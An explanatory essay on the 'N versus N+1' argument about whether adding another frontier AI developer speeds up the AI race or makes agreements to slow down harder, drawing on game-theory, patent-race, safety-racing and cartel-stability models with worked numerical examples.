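# Does another AI developer make the race harder to control? The N versus N+1 argument

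## What the N versus N+1 argument says

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and each wants to reach the next level first. Some researchers think this competition could end in catastrophe, either because a company loses control of a system it built in a hurry or because somebody uses such a system to do enormous harm. According to the N versus N+1 argument, if N groups are already racing, one more speeds up the race and makes it harder for them all to agree to slow down. Its proponents apply the argument even to a group whose founders sincerely care about safety.

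They usually have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Sam Altman told Elon Musk in May 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first, according to an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two later co-founded OpenAI. Seven OpenAI employees then left to found Anthropic, partly because, according to Fortune, they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

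Two terms will save some words. A frontier developer is a group building AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. A newcomer is the developer that takes the count from N to N+1. Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. Pacing, which means deliberately advancing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up, protects people only if every frontier developer does it. A single developer that refuses can build the dangerous system by itself.
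2. A developer that fears its rivals cuts its safety effort (the time, staff and computing power it spends on making a system safe), and a newcomer is one more rival to outrun.
3. An agreement to slow down needs the consent of every frontier developer, and a newcomer is one more party that can refuse.
4. So founding another frontier developer does harm, whatever its founders want.

The premises don't depend on the founders' intentions, so the conclusion applies to good and bad founders. Anyone who wants to resist it has to show that intentions matter, for instance by arguing that a newcomer that gives more weight to safety than the existing developers do would change how its rivals behave. The first premise is a little too strong. A group that is years behind can race without doing much damage until it catches up, so "every frontier developer" has to mean every developer close enough to the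 front to matter.

The argument combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The speed claim is that, when no agreement exists, each developer hurries more as the number of rivals grows. The formal model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* has this result. The agreement claim is that another developer makes a deal less likely. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* separates the two. Anthropic may not bring powerful AI any closer, since several other organisations were already racing and none wants to fall behind. But its presence, and its public talk of gaining a durable advantage, might still draw in more companies and governments and make them more hostile to each other. That would make a deal less likely without changing the pace. Conversely, a newcomer could push everyone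 to hurry while being willing to sign any treaty it was offered.

### Three things "one more developer" can mean

A lot of disagreement about the argument comes from people comparing different pairs of worlds.

In the simplest comparison, the newcomer brings money and staff that would not otherwise have gone into AI, so total effort rises along with the number of developers. Progress would then speed up even if nobody felt any rivalry, because more people are working on it. A faster race after such an entry is therefore weak evidence that competition caused the acceleration.

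Fragmentation differs in that the same total staff and computing power are divided among more developers. The LessWrong question *Is there an analysis of the common consideration* asks whether splitting one laboratory in two raises the risk. The worry is that people who used to cooperate now compete, so they rush and neglect safety work in particular. The same post lists reasons for doubt. Two half-sized laboratories may get less done than one whole one, just as people would surely get less done if everybody worked alone. Competition may speed up straightforward engineering, such as training larger versions of a known design, while making lucky discoveries rarer, in which case the effect on risk depends on whether powerful AI still needs a breakthrough. Rivals also stop publishing their methods sooner, which slows everyone else. And laboratories may compete on safety as well as capability,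 to attract staff or prepare for regulation. Because a split adds no resources, it speeds up development only if the effect of rivalry outweighs the lost efficiency.

The N versus N+1 argument does not apply if the newcomer displaces a rival that would otherwise have appeared, because the number of developers is the same either way. All that matters then is which of the two is safer. The LessWrong post grants this but adds that the newcomer may arrive earlier than the rival would have. This exception holds only if the rival stays out. If a safer laboratory enters to displace a worse one and fails, the race has one more developer.

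Actual foundings combine new resources with resources drawn from existing developers. *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview, describes OpenAI as having about 55 staff and being funded by donations, chiefly from Musk, Altman and the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz. The donations were new money, but Amodei, who joined a few months after OpenAI started, had come from Google and Baidu, so his move was a small case of fragmentation.

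### The dilemma and the externality

The speed claim borrows its reasoning from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a compact version in which two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. The arithmetic is the same for two companies.

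Each developer either holds back or accelerates. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. The table uses A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10, which are invented for illustration. Each cell gives Developer 1's expected payoff, then Developer 2's.

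| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Developer 1 accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

The 74, for example, is an 80% chance of 100 plus a 20% chance of 20, minus the loss of 10. If its rival holds back, Developer 1 gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, Developer 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by holding back. Accelerating is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both accelerate and get 50 when they could both have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The name comes from the standard story, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both betrayed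 each other.

Both developers accelerating is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. If one slows down alone, its payoff falls from 50 to 26. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either developer can raise its payoff from 60 to 74 by accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues show that the dilemma arises when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The difference A − B is the prize, what a developer gains by arriving ahead of its rival. With the figures above, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24 and the cost c is 10, so the dilemma arises. If the cost is 30 instead, mutual restraint still gives each developer 60, but a developer that breaks it gets only 54, so mutual restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains one, because it gives each developer 30 and slowing down alone would give 6. Game theorists call this a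 coordination game. Each developer prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

The model assumes that a single accelerating player imposes the full cost c on both players, which is the opening premise of the N versus N+1 argument in numerical form. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating players were more dangerous than one.

But the table has only two developers, and they are already in the dilemma. A third can't create it, and if both are already going as fast as they can, a third can't speed them up. So the prisoner's dilemma alone doesn't show that adding a developer makes the race harder to control. The argument requires a further assumption. Speed might come in degrees, so that another rival can always make the others go a little faster. Or the existing developers might be in the coordination game, or near it, and the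 newcomer might push them out of it. People who cite the prisoner's dilemma against a new laboratory often leave out this assumption.

The table also illustrates externalities, which the later arguments rely on. An externality is a harm or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people, so the person acting has no selfish reason to count it. With the original figures, if Developer 1 breaks a mutual restraint, it gains 24 from better odds of winning and loses 10 from added risk, a net gain of 14. Its rival loses 34, made up of the 24 in odds that Developer 1 gained and another 10 from added risk. The rival's 10 is a hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. The combined payoff falls from 120 to 100, even though Developer 1 is better off. If the developers are companies rather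 than countries, the table omits far more of the harm, because it leaves out nearly everyone who would suffer in a catastrophe.

### Where the thought comes from

The worry that another developer makes the AI race harder to control is older than the name "N versus N+1". It developed around OpenAI, whose founding gave DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, a serious rival.

The early complaints differed. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written within days of OpenAI's launch, has a parable in which well-meaning elites break the monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing building instructions to every household, with disastrous results. That objection is about how many people can get hold of a dangerous technology, so it would apply equally to a single developer that gave everything away.

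Hoffman makes the claim about speed in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Hoffman argues that with a comfortable lead, DeepMind could stop and check its work before doing something really dangerous. A credible close competitor takes away that slack, so DeepMind becomes "more dangerous, not less", however risky it was on its own. This can happen even if neither team is reckless. One team worries that the other will release something unsafe, so it skips a few precautions to get there first. The other team, which trusts itself more than it trusts its rival, sees the rushing and rushes too.

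Amodei raised the agreement claim as a question in the 2017 interview. Wiblin asked how AI organisations could avoid an arms race, and Amodei answered that it helped that people at OpenAI and DeepMind were friends and worked together. He then asked "how does that scale to there being a lot of organizations", and said he hoped it could but that it was not easy. He didn't say that nobody should found another organisation, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

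Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since said that the launch of OpenAI "torpedoed" an earlier plan centred on DeepMind, Windows Central reports. Musk, who helped launch OpenAI, now sounds resigned. He told The Economist that with rivals like OpenAI and Anthropic on the rise, "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", according to MyJoyOnline.

The idea now circulates mostly as a joke. Nielsen's *How AI Labs Proliferate* adapts an xkcd cartoon about technical standards. In this version, there are 14 competing AI laboratories, somebody declares that none of them can be trusted with superintelligence and that the responsible thing is to build it themselves, and soon there are 15. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, urges the company's worried staff to try the "radical and very novel idea" of starting a safer laboratory, with a nonprofit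 board that can fire the chief executive, which is roughly how OpenAI began. Both jokes are aimed at founders who overestimate how responsible they are. The N versus N+1 argument is harsher because it applies even when the founders are right about being the responsible ones. The April Fools' post touches on this when the imaginary laboratory gives its own safety policy some "wiggle room" in case the race becomes too competitive.

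### How many developers there are now

By a strict count, there are about three frontier developers in the autumn of 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported talk of a "generational leap" when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's models topped most independent benchmarks in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That same month, Musk called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Google DeepMind is usually counted as the third.

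After that, N depends on where one draws the line, so it is less precise than the notation suggests. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, has the money and the ambition, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that all 11 of his original co-founders had left and that critics faulted its models for trailing Anthropic's and OpenAI's on benchmarks. Some people who worry about the race count it anyway, along with Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

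The number of AI companies below the frontier is growing quickly. Researchers have been leaving the large companies to start what investors call neolabs, research-led companies that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and often have little or nothing to sell. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion raised. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the trend, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion raised over three years.

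This does not mean that N has gone from three to 32. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories in The Economist's count had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code, much of it research demonstrations. Even the best funded are small next to the leaders. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 with the sole stated aim of building a safe superintelligence, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion; Anthropic's was $965 billion in May 2026. Ashu Garg, a partner at the investment firm Foundation Capital, expects that the "vast majority" of neolabs will never cross the technical gap (remarks reposted by Low, 2026). Neolabs also struggle to keep their staff. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded and which had raised $2 billion, lost two of its other founders to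 OpenAI in January 2026.

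## The case that one more developer speeds up the race

Economists modelled races with varying numbers of entrants long before the race to build AI. Their standard case is the patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to finish gets the reward. These models include no risk of catastrophe and no safety effort that firms could cut, so they address only the simplest part of the speed claim, which is whether another entrant makes the invention arrive sooner.

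### Patent races

One more developer speeds up the race in both of the classic models, but the existing firms react differently in each. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each pay a lump sum at the start. A firm that pays more has a higher rate of success, which is its chance of finishing in the next short stretch of time if nobody has finished yet. When a rival joins, every existing firm pays less, but the invention still comes sooner on average because the newcomer adds more effort than the others cut.

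Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply to an earlier paper with the same main title, changed how firms pay for research. In their model, firms pay a fixed entry cost and then spend continuously until one of them wins. When a rival joins, each firm spends more, so the invention comes sooner because there are more firms and each is trying harder.

The disagreement stems from when the firms pay. A firm that pays up front loses the money whether it wins or not. A new rival lowers its chance of winning, so the last million it planned to spend now has a lower expected return, and it trims its budget. A firm that pays as it goes also has a lower chance of winning. But the race will probably end sooner, so the firm will pay for less time and have less time to succeed. It therefore does better to spend faster.

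The table shows a made-up example. The reward is $100 million, nobody discounts the future, there is no entry cost, and a firm's yearly rate of success is one tenth of the square root of its spending in millions of dollars.

| Firms | Paying up front: each firm spends | Average wait | Paying as they go: each firm spends per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5m | 17 months | $11.1m | 18 months |
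| 3 | $11.1m | 12 months | $16.0m | 10 months |
| 4 | $9.4m | 10 months | $18.4m | 7 months |

AI development has both kinds of cost. A data centre that a company has already paid for is like Loury's lump sum, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are like Lee and Wilde's running costs. So the patent models don't settle whether existing developers speed up when a newcomer arrives. They support the weaker claim that the invention comes sooner, at least if the newcomer brings its own money. Neither model covers fragmentation, because both assume that a new firm takes no resources from existing firms.

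Loury also found that, for any fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all the firms together. A firm counts the improvement in its own chance of winning and ignores the matching loss to its rivals, so it overspends even when the invention is harmless.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added the danger. In their model, N developers compete to build the first powerful AI, and a developer can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. They use four quantities:

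- Capability, c, is how good a developer is at building AI. Each developer's capability is a random draw between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a developer gains by skimping.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a developer chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The developer with the highest c − s wins the race. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
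- Enmity, e, is how much a developer minds a rival's success. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. With e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information can take three forms. Developers may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everybody's.

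The case in which nobody knows anything is the easiest to solve, and it shows where the number of developers comes in.

1. Since all the developers have the same information, look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/N.
2. Suppose one developer lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, however many rivals it has.
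3. If it wins instead of a rival, its expected payoff is s rather than s(1 − e), a gain of se. So cutting safety brings a benefit of d × se/μ.
4. The cut also makes its own system more dangerous by d, which matters only if it wins. That happens with probability 1/N, so the cost is d/N.
5. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives s = μ/(eN). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(eN). If μ is at least eN, every developer takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

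When another developer joins the race, each developer gains as much as before from cutting a corner but risks less, because its own system is less likely to be the one that gets built. In the model, enmity and the number of developers affect the danger only through their product, so going from two developers to three raises the danger exactly as much as increasing the enmity between two developers by 50%.

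In this model, unlike in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a new developer can turn harmless competition into a harmful race. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two developers take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. When a third joins, the safety level falls to two thirds and the chance of disaster rises to 33%.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the other two cases are messier. At an enmity of 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

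| | Two developers | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters less (μ = 1)** | | | |
| Nobody's capability known | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only own capability known | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability known | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| **Skill matters more (μ = 5)** | | | |
| Nobody's capability known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only own capability known | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability known | 10% | 14% | 22% |

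Extra developers make the race safer only when skill matters a lot and each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that situation only the weaker developers take risks, since the strong ones expect to win anyway, and a weak developer is less likely to win when there are more developers. Five developers are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, which means the difference in skill between the best and worst possible developers is nearly four times what anyone could gain by abandoning safety completely.

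That exception probably doesn't describe the frontier today. Developers release their models and outsiders test them, so rivals know a good deal about one another, although they can't see unreleased systems. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was the closest to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. An additional developer never lowers the risk in either the no-information case or the case where rivals know about one another.

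The model determines who wins and how careful the winner is, but not when AI arrives. So it supports the claim that rivals cut safety effort, which is only part of the claim that they speed up. It also assumes that every newcomer has the same enmity and reasons in the same way as everyone else, which rules out a careful newcomer.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. Safety spending lowers the chance of doom and delays AGI's arrival. In its report on this model, UChicago News described competition as favouring speed over safety.

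Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' fragmentation result is the most direct support for the speed claim, because the additional companies bring no extra money. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, total spending on speed still rises, and so does the conditional risk of doom (the chance of doom if AGI arrives). The companies take the extra spending from safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more companies enter. Splitting a real laboratory could still slow development if the two halves lost enough efficiency.

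Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative because the danger outweighs the reward, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

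Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose a company values a catastrophe at −100, winning at 10, and losing a race that ends without catastrophe at 0. If its one rival builds the system alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so staying out is worth −20. If the company joins, the chance rises to 22%, but the company has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, so joining is worth (0.78 × 0.5 × 10) − (0.22 × 100), or −18.1. The company does better by joining, even though this makes catastrophe more likely and it would much prefer that nobody built the system, which would be worth 0. Altman's 2015 email to Musk started from the same premise, that AI was coming anyway.

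Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also lower conditional doom risk, because they have enough for both safety and speed, but above that number it raises the risk. A newcomer could therefore do harm without changing anyone's resources, if its arrival takes the industry past the critical number. That number presumably depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much the winner gets, so we can't tell from this result alone whether three frontier developers are too many. In the same model, a cautious public developer could improve the outcome.

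### The racing hurdle

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of each additional developer. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

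A slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous system. In Gan's main scenario, the gain in knowledge outweighs the added exposure, so delay reduces risk. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, which corresponds to an 11% probability of catastrophe.

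A developer in a hurry reaches the most dangerous stage knowing little about safety, so another month is worth a lot. A slow developer already knows a great deal and gains less from another month. A developer therefore slows down until the value of a month has fallen to a level Gan calls the racing hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept another month of delay. A higher hurdle means a faster race. The hurdle is

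N r + k(N − 1)P/(P + N B).

Here N is the number of developers. The discount rate, r, is how much a developer gains by receiving its payoff a month earlier, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. P is the prize, and B is the value each developer keeps even if it loses, provided there is no catastrophe. Gan sets P at three times B. k measures how much winning the prize depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

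Suppose one developer speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. It gains r from the earlier payoff and k(N − 1)/N × P/(P + N B) from better odds of winning the prize. It weighs these gains against the extra danger to itself. Gan assumes that each developer accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a developer that speeds up alone adds only one Nth of the danger that would result if they all did. The developer stops speeding up when one Nth of the value of a month equals its gains, and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula for the hurdle.

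With three developers, the first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The prize term is 0.075 × 2 × 3/(3 + 3), which is 7.5%. The hurdle is therefore 8.3% a month after rounding. The same calculation for two and four developers gives:

| Developers | First term, N r | Prize term | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
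| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Both terms grow with N. The first grows because each added rival increases the hazard externality, as each developer counts a smaller share of the danger. The second grows because there is another rival to take the prize from, which is also why Loury's firms overspent. Somebody wins the prize no matter how fast the developers go, so the industry as a whole gains nothing when one developer takes it from another.

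The third developer adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four developers already put everything except the 5% for safety into research.

For comparison, Gan calculates what the three developers would choose under a common rule, a speed limit that binds them all. The rule that maximizes the industry's profits would put only 0.06% of computing power into capability research and stretch the takeoff to 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. The hurdle under such a rule is just r, because no developer can overtake another and the industry takes the whole hazard into account.

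The pace also depends on how important it is to arrive early. If arriving early were half as important (half the value of k), three developers would face a 49% probability of catastrophe, slightly less than the 53% for two developers at the original value. On these numbers, halving the importance of arriving early would help about as much as removing one of three developers.

### If each newcomer brings its own danger

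In the calculation above, Gan holds the industry's total hazard at a given speed constant, however many developers there are. If a fourth developer appears, the hazard from each of the other three therefore falls by a quarter. This is unrealistic, because a newcomer would not make its rivals' systems safer just by existing. Gan makes the assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, and also works out what happens if each developer's hazard is fixed instead.

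In that version, every developer carries the hazard that it would carry in a three-developer industry. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)P/(P + N B).

The first term no longer depends on N, because a newcomer doesn't reduce the share of the danger that each developer takes into account. The hazard externality therefore no longer strengthens the incentive to race as developers join. One part of the prize term still grows with N, because there are more rivals to overtake, while the other part shrinks, because the prize becomes a smaller share of everything the industry stands to lose.

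With the same inputs as before, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Because it falls after three, a fourth developer would make the others race slightly less hard.

Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because each newcomer is another source of danger. If each of four developers raced as hard as each of three, the cumulative hazard would rise by a third and the probability of catastrophe would go from 75% to 84%. In Gan's calculations, each developer races a little less hard when there are four, which offsets some of the increase. Gan presents this as a numerical finding for particular inputs, not as a general theorem.

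I think this version is closer to what happens when somebody founds a new frontier developer. In it, each newcomer from the fourth developer onward does harm by running one more dangerous project, but it doesn't make the others hurry.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further and finds that two competitors are the worst case and each additional one makes the race less reckless, provided the competitors value winning no more than they fear catastrophe. In the model, each competitor decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the competitor win, but also make a catastrophe more likely. Only the least restricted technology determines whether a catastrophe happens. This result is nearly the opposite of that of the later fixed-pool model, which Polborn developed with two other economists.

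In Polborn's model, catastrophe can become less likely as players join, partly because a small advantage is less likely to beat three rivals than one. The main harm a player suffers in a catastrophe also doesn't shrink as others join: "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In an example where the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from catastrophe and a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three and 35% with four.

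Those figures describe the safest equilibrium. Everyone being totally reckless is always an equilibrium too, because if one player imposes no restrictions, the others gain nothing by holding back. The player that most wants to win also sets the level of recklessness for all of them, so a newcomer can still make things worse if it wants to win more than the existing players do. A single developer would be safer than two, so on this account it was the second developer's entry that increased the danger. If DeepMind was first and OpenAI second, Anthropic's arrival would have helped slightly.

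Polborn and Gan disagree less than it seems. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard per developer, the prize term has the same algebraic form as the corresponding term in Polborn's model. Both are proportional to

(N − 1)p/(N² + N p),

where p is the value of winning compared with what a catastrophe would take from a developer that hadn't won. In Gan's notation p is P/B. This expression rises with N until N reaches about 1 + √(1 + p) and falls afterwards. Gan sets p at 3, so the peak is at three developers. Polborn assumes that p is at most 1, in which case no newcomer after the second makes it larger. If p were 15, the peak would be at five.

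Whether another developer makes the others hurry depends heavily on how much a losing developer keeps. If the winner takes nearly everything, newcomers should continue to speed up the race well past three developers. The effect should fade early if a losing company would still have a good business, or if developers value their own survival much more than winning.

The two models still differ on whether risks add up. In Gan's version, every developer's systems contribute to the total, so more developers mean more risk even if each slows down. In Polborn's, the most reckless developer determines the risk, so an equally careful newcomer adds none of its own. The N versus N+1 argument starts from the premise that one developer can build the dangerous system by itself. That premise holds in both models, but it isn't enough to establish whether ten equally careful developers are more dangerous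 than three.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan's percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the figure of three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that three racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then picks the value of k that makes them do so, which means the middle row of the table is an input. The model then calculates how far the numbers move when a developer leaves or joins.

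The direction of that movement is fairly robust, because the hurdle rises with N for any positive values of r, k, P and B as long as the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. The size of the movement is much less certain. If the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months at the baseline research share and k stays the same, three developers already put 95% of their computing power into research, so a fourth couldn't speed them up. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, so developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

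The 75% starting probability also affects how much of the race comes from the prize. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under racing with the probability under the common rule, then calculates how much of the difference disappears if speed no longer helps anyone win. The share is 91% with a starting probability of 75%, and 69% with a starting probability of 25%. Both shares are lower if the hazard externality is removed first, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%. So with the 25% starting probability, the hazard externality explains more than half of the difference on average.

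Gan's treatment of safety effort is a bigger problem. In the Armstrong model, cutting safety is the only way to get ahead, and in the fixed-pool model the extra speed comes from reducing safety effort. Gan holds safety effort at 5% of computing power, so all the additional research uses computing power that would have gone to customers. With four developers, customers get none for more than a year. A real company would run out of money, or at least come under pressure from its investors. This can happen in the model because revenue during the takeoff doesn't count towards a developer's payoff, which Gan lists among the model's limits.

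It is hard to say which way that biases the results. Companies that need revenue would probably race less hard than the model predicts. But companies that could cut safety would have another way to go faster, and the 5% floor hides the effect that most worried Armstrong and colleagues. Gan also tries higher safety shares. If every developer has to put 25% into safety, research rises from 50% to 75% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The extra racing cancels part of the benefit, but most of it remains relative to the starting point.

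### Whether danger slows the racers down

All of these models give developers some reason to fear a catastrophe, and that fear might be enough to stop them racing. Economists disagree about how much it restrains them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no effect. Every player suffers the same catastrophe, so the risk appears on both sides of the decision about when to deploy and cancels out, however severe the catastrophe is.

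Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different result. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and then depends on how far ahead it is. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. In between, either can happen. A company's speed affects its own chance of disaster in this model, so the danger doesn't cancel out.

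A two-company model can't show what a third would do, but another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), includes an argument that extends to any number. Companies advance until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. If they are all rational and can see at once when a rival stops, none of them will go beyond a certain limit. The limit is the point at which a company would stop even if it expected its rivals to stand still. Once there, each company knows that if it stops, the others will see it and stop too. With more companies, the argument takes more steps but still holds.

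A newcomer might still change the point at which companies stop racing. Suppose each company's market share depends on how advanced it is. A small lead takes customers from every rival, and a company with a third of the market has more to gain, relative to its current share, than one with half. So three companies could go further than two before stopping, though this is a much milder problem than an endless race. The result is weaker when information about rivals is slow or unreliable.

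Competition can also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when companies deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of being first can lead them to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company may instead hold back to learn from a rival's experience with a risky system. A newcomer eager to deploy would give cautious companies someone to learn from, although this would help little if the first failure were catastrophic.

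## The case that one more developer makes agreement harder

A new developer that didn't make the others go faster could still do harm by making an agreement to slow down less likely. In Gan's main scenario, three developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe if they race and 6% under a common rule. On those numbers, if such a newcomer lowered the chance of a common rule by ten percentage points, it would raise the probability of catastrophe by about seven points.

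Developers have to reach an agreement and then keep it. Economists know more about the second step, because they have spent decades studying why cartels collapse.

### Keeping a deal

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) for the European Commission's competition department, explains how firms can keep prices high without signing an agreement. Because nobody enforces such an arrangement, it lasts only if each firm expects to lose more from its rivals' retaliation than it could gain by cheating. Supporters of pacing want AI developers to sustain a similar arrangement, so the conditions that regulators welcome because they make collusion harder are usually bad for pacing.

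In the simplest case, N firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they all keep the price high, they share a profit of π in each period, so each gets π/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns all of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

Let δ be what a dollar in the next period is worth to a firm now. A firm that keeps to the deal expects

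π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/N)/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats gets π. Keeping to the deal is at least as good when (π/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Suppose the profit is $60 million a year and δ is 0.6. With two firms, keeping to the deal is worth $30 million/0.4, or $75 million, to each firm, which is more than the $60 million from cheating. With three, it is worth $20 million/0.4, or $50 million, so each firm would rather cheat.

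| Firms | Lowest δ at which the deal holds | Equivalent interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |

Each added firm reduces what the others get from keeping the deal and increases what any of them could take by breaking it. But the effect shrinks quickly. The third firm raises the threshold by 0.17 and the sixth by only 0.03.

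The threshold determines whether a deal could last, not whether firms will make one. Competing hard in every period is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the firms are. Ivaldi and colleagues think larger groups also find it harder to agree on terms, but they admit that economists have written little about this.

### What carries over to AI developers

A cartel member's temptation to cheat grows with the number of members, and this applies fairly well to AI developers, since breaking a pacing deal among five lets a developer overtake four rivals, compared with one in a deal between two. Each cartel member also benefits less as the cartel grows, because the members divide a fixed sum of money, but this doesn't apply to AI developers, since a developer's survival isn't worth less to it when a sixth developer survives too.

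Suppose restraint is worth 10 a year to each developer, however many there are. A developer that cheats makes a one-off gain of 20 × (N − 1)/N from overtaking its rivals. Everyone then races, and the benefit of restraint disappears. With these invented figures, the threshold is 0.50 for two developers, 0.57 for three and 0.625 for six. It still rises with each added developer, but much more slowly than in the table.

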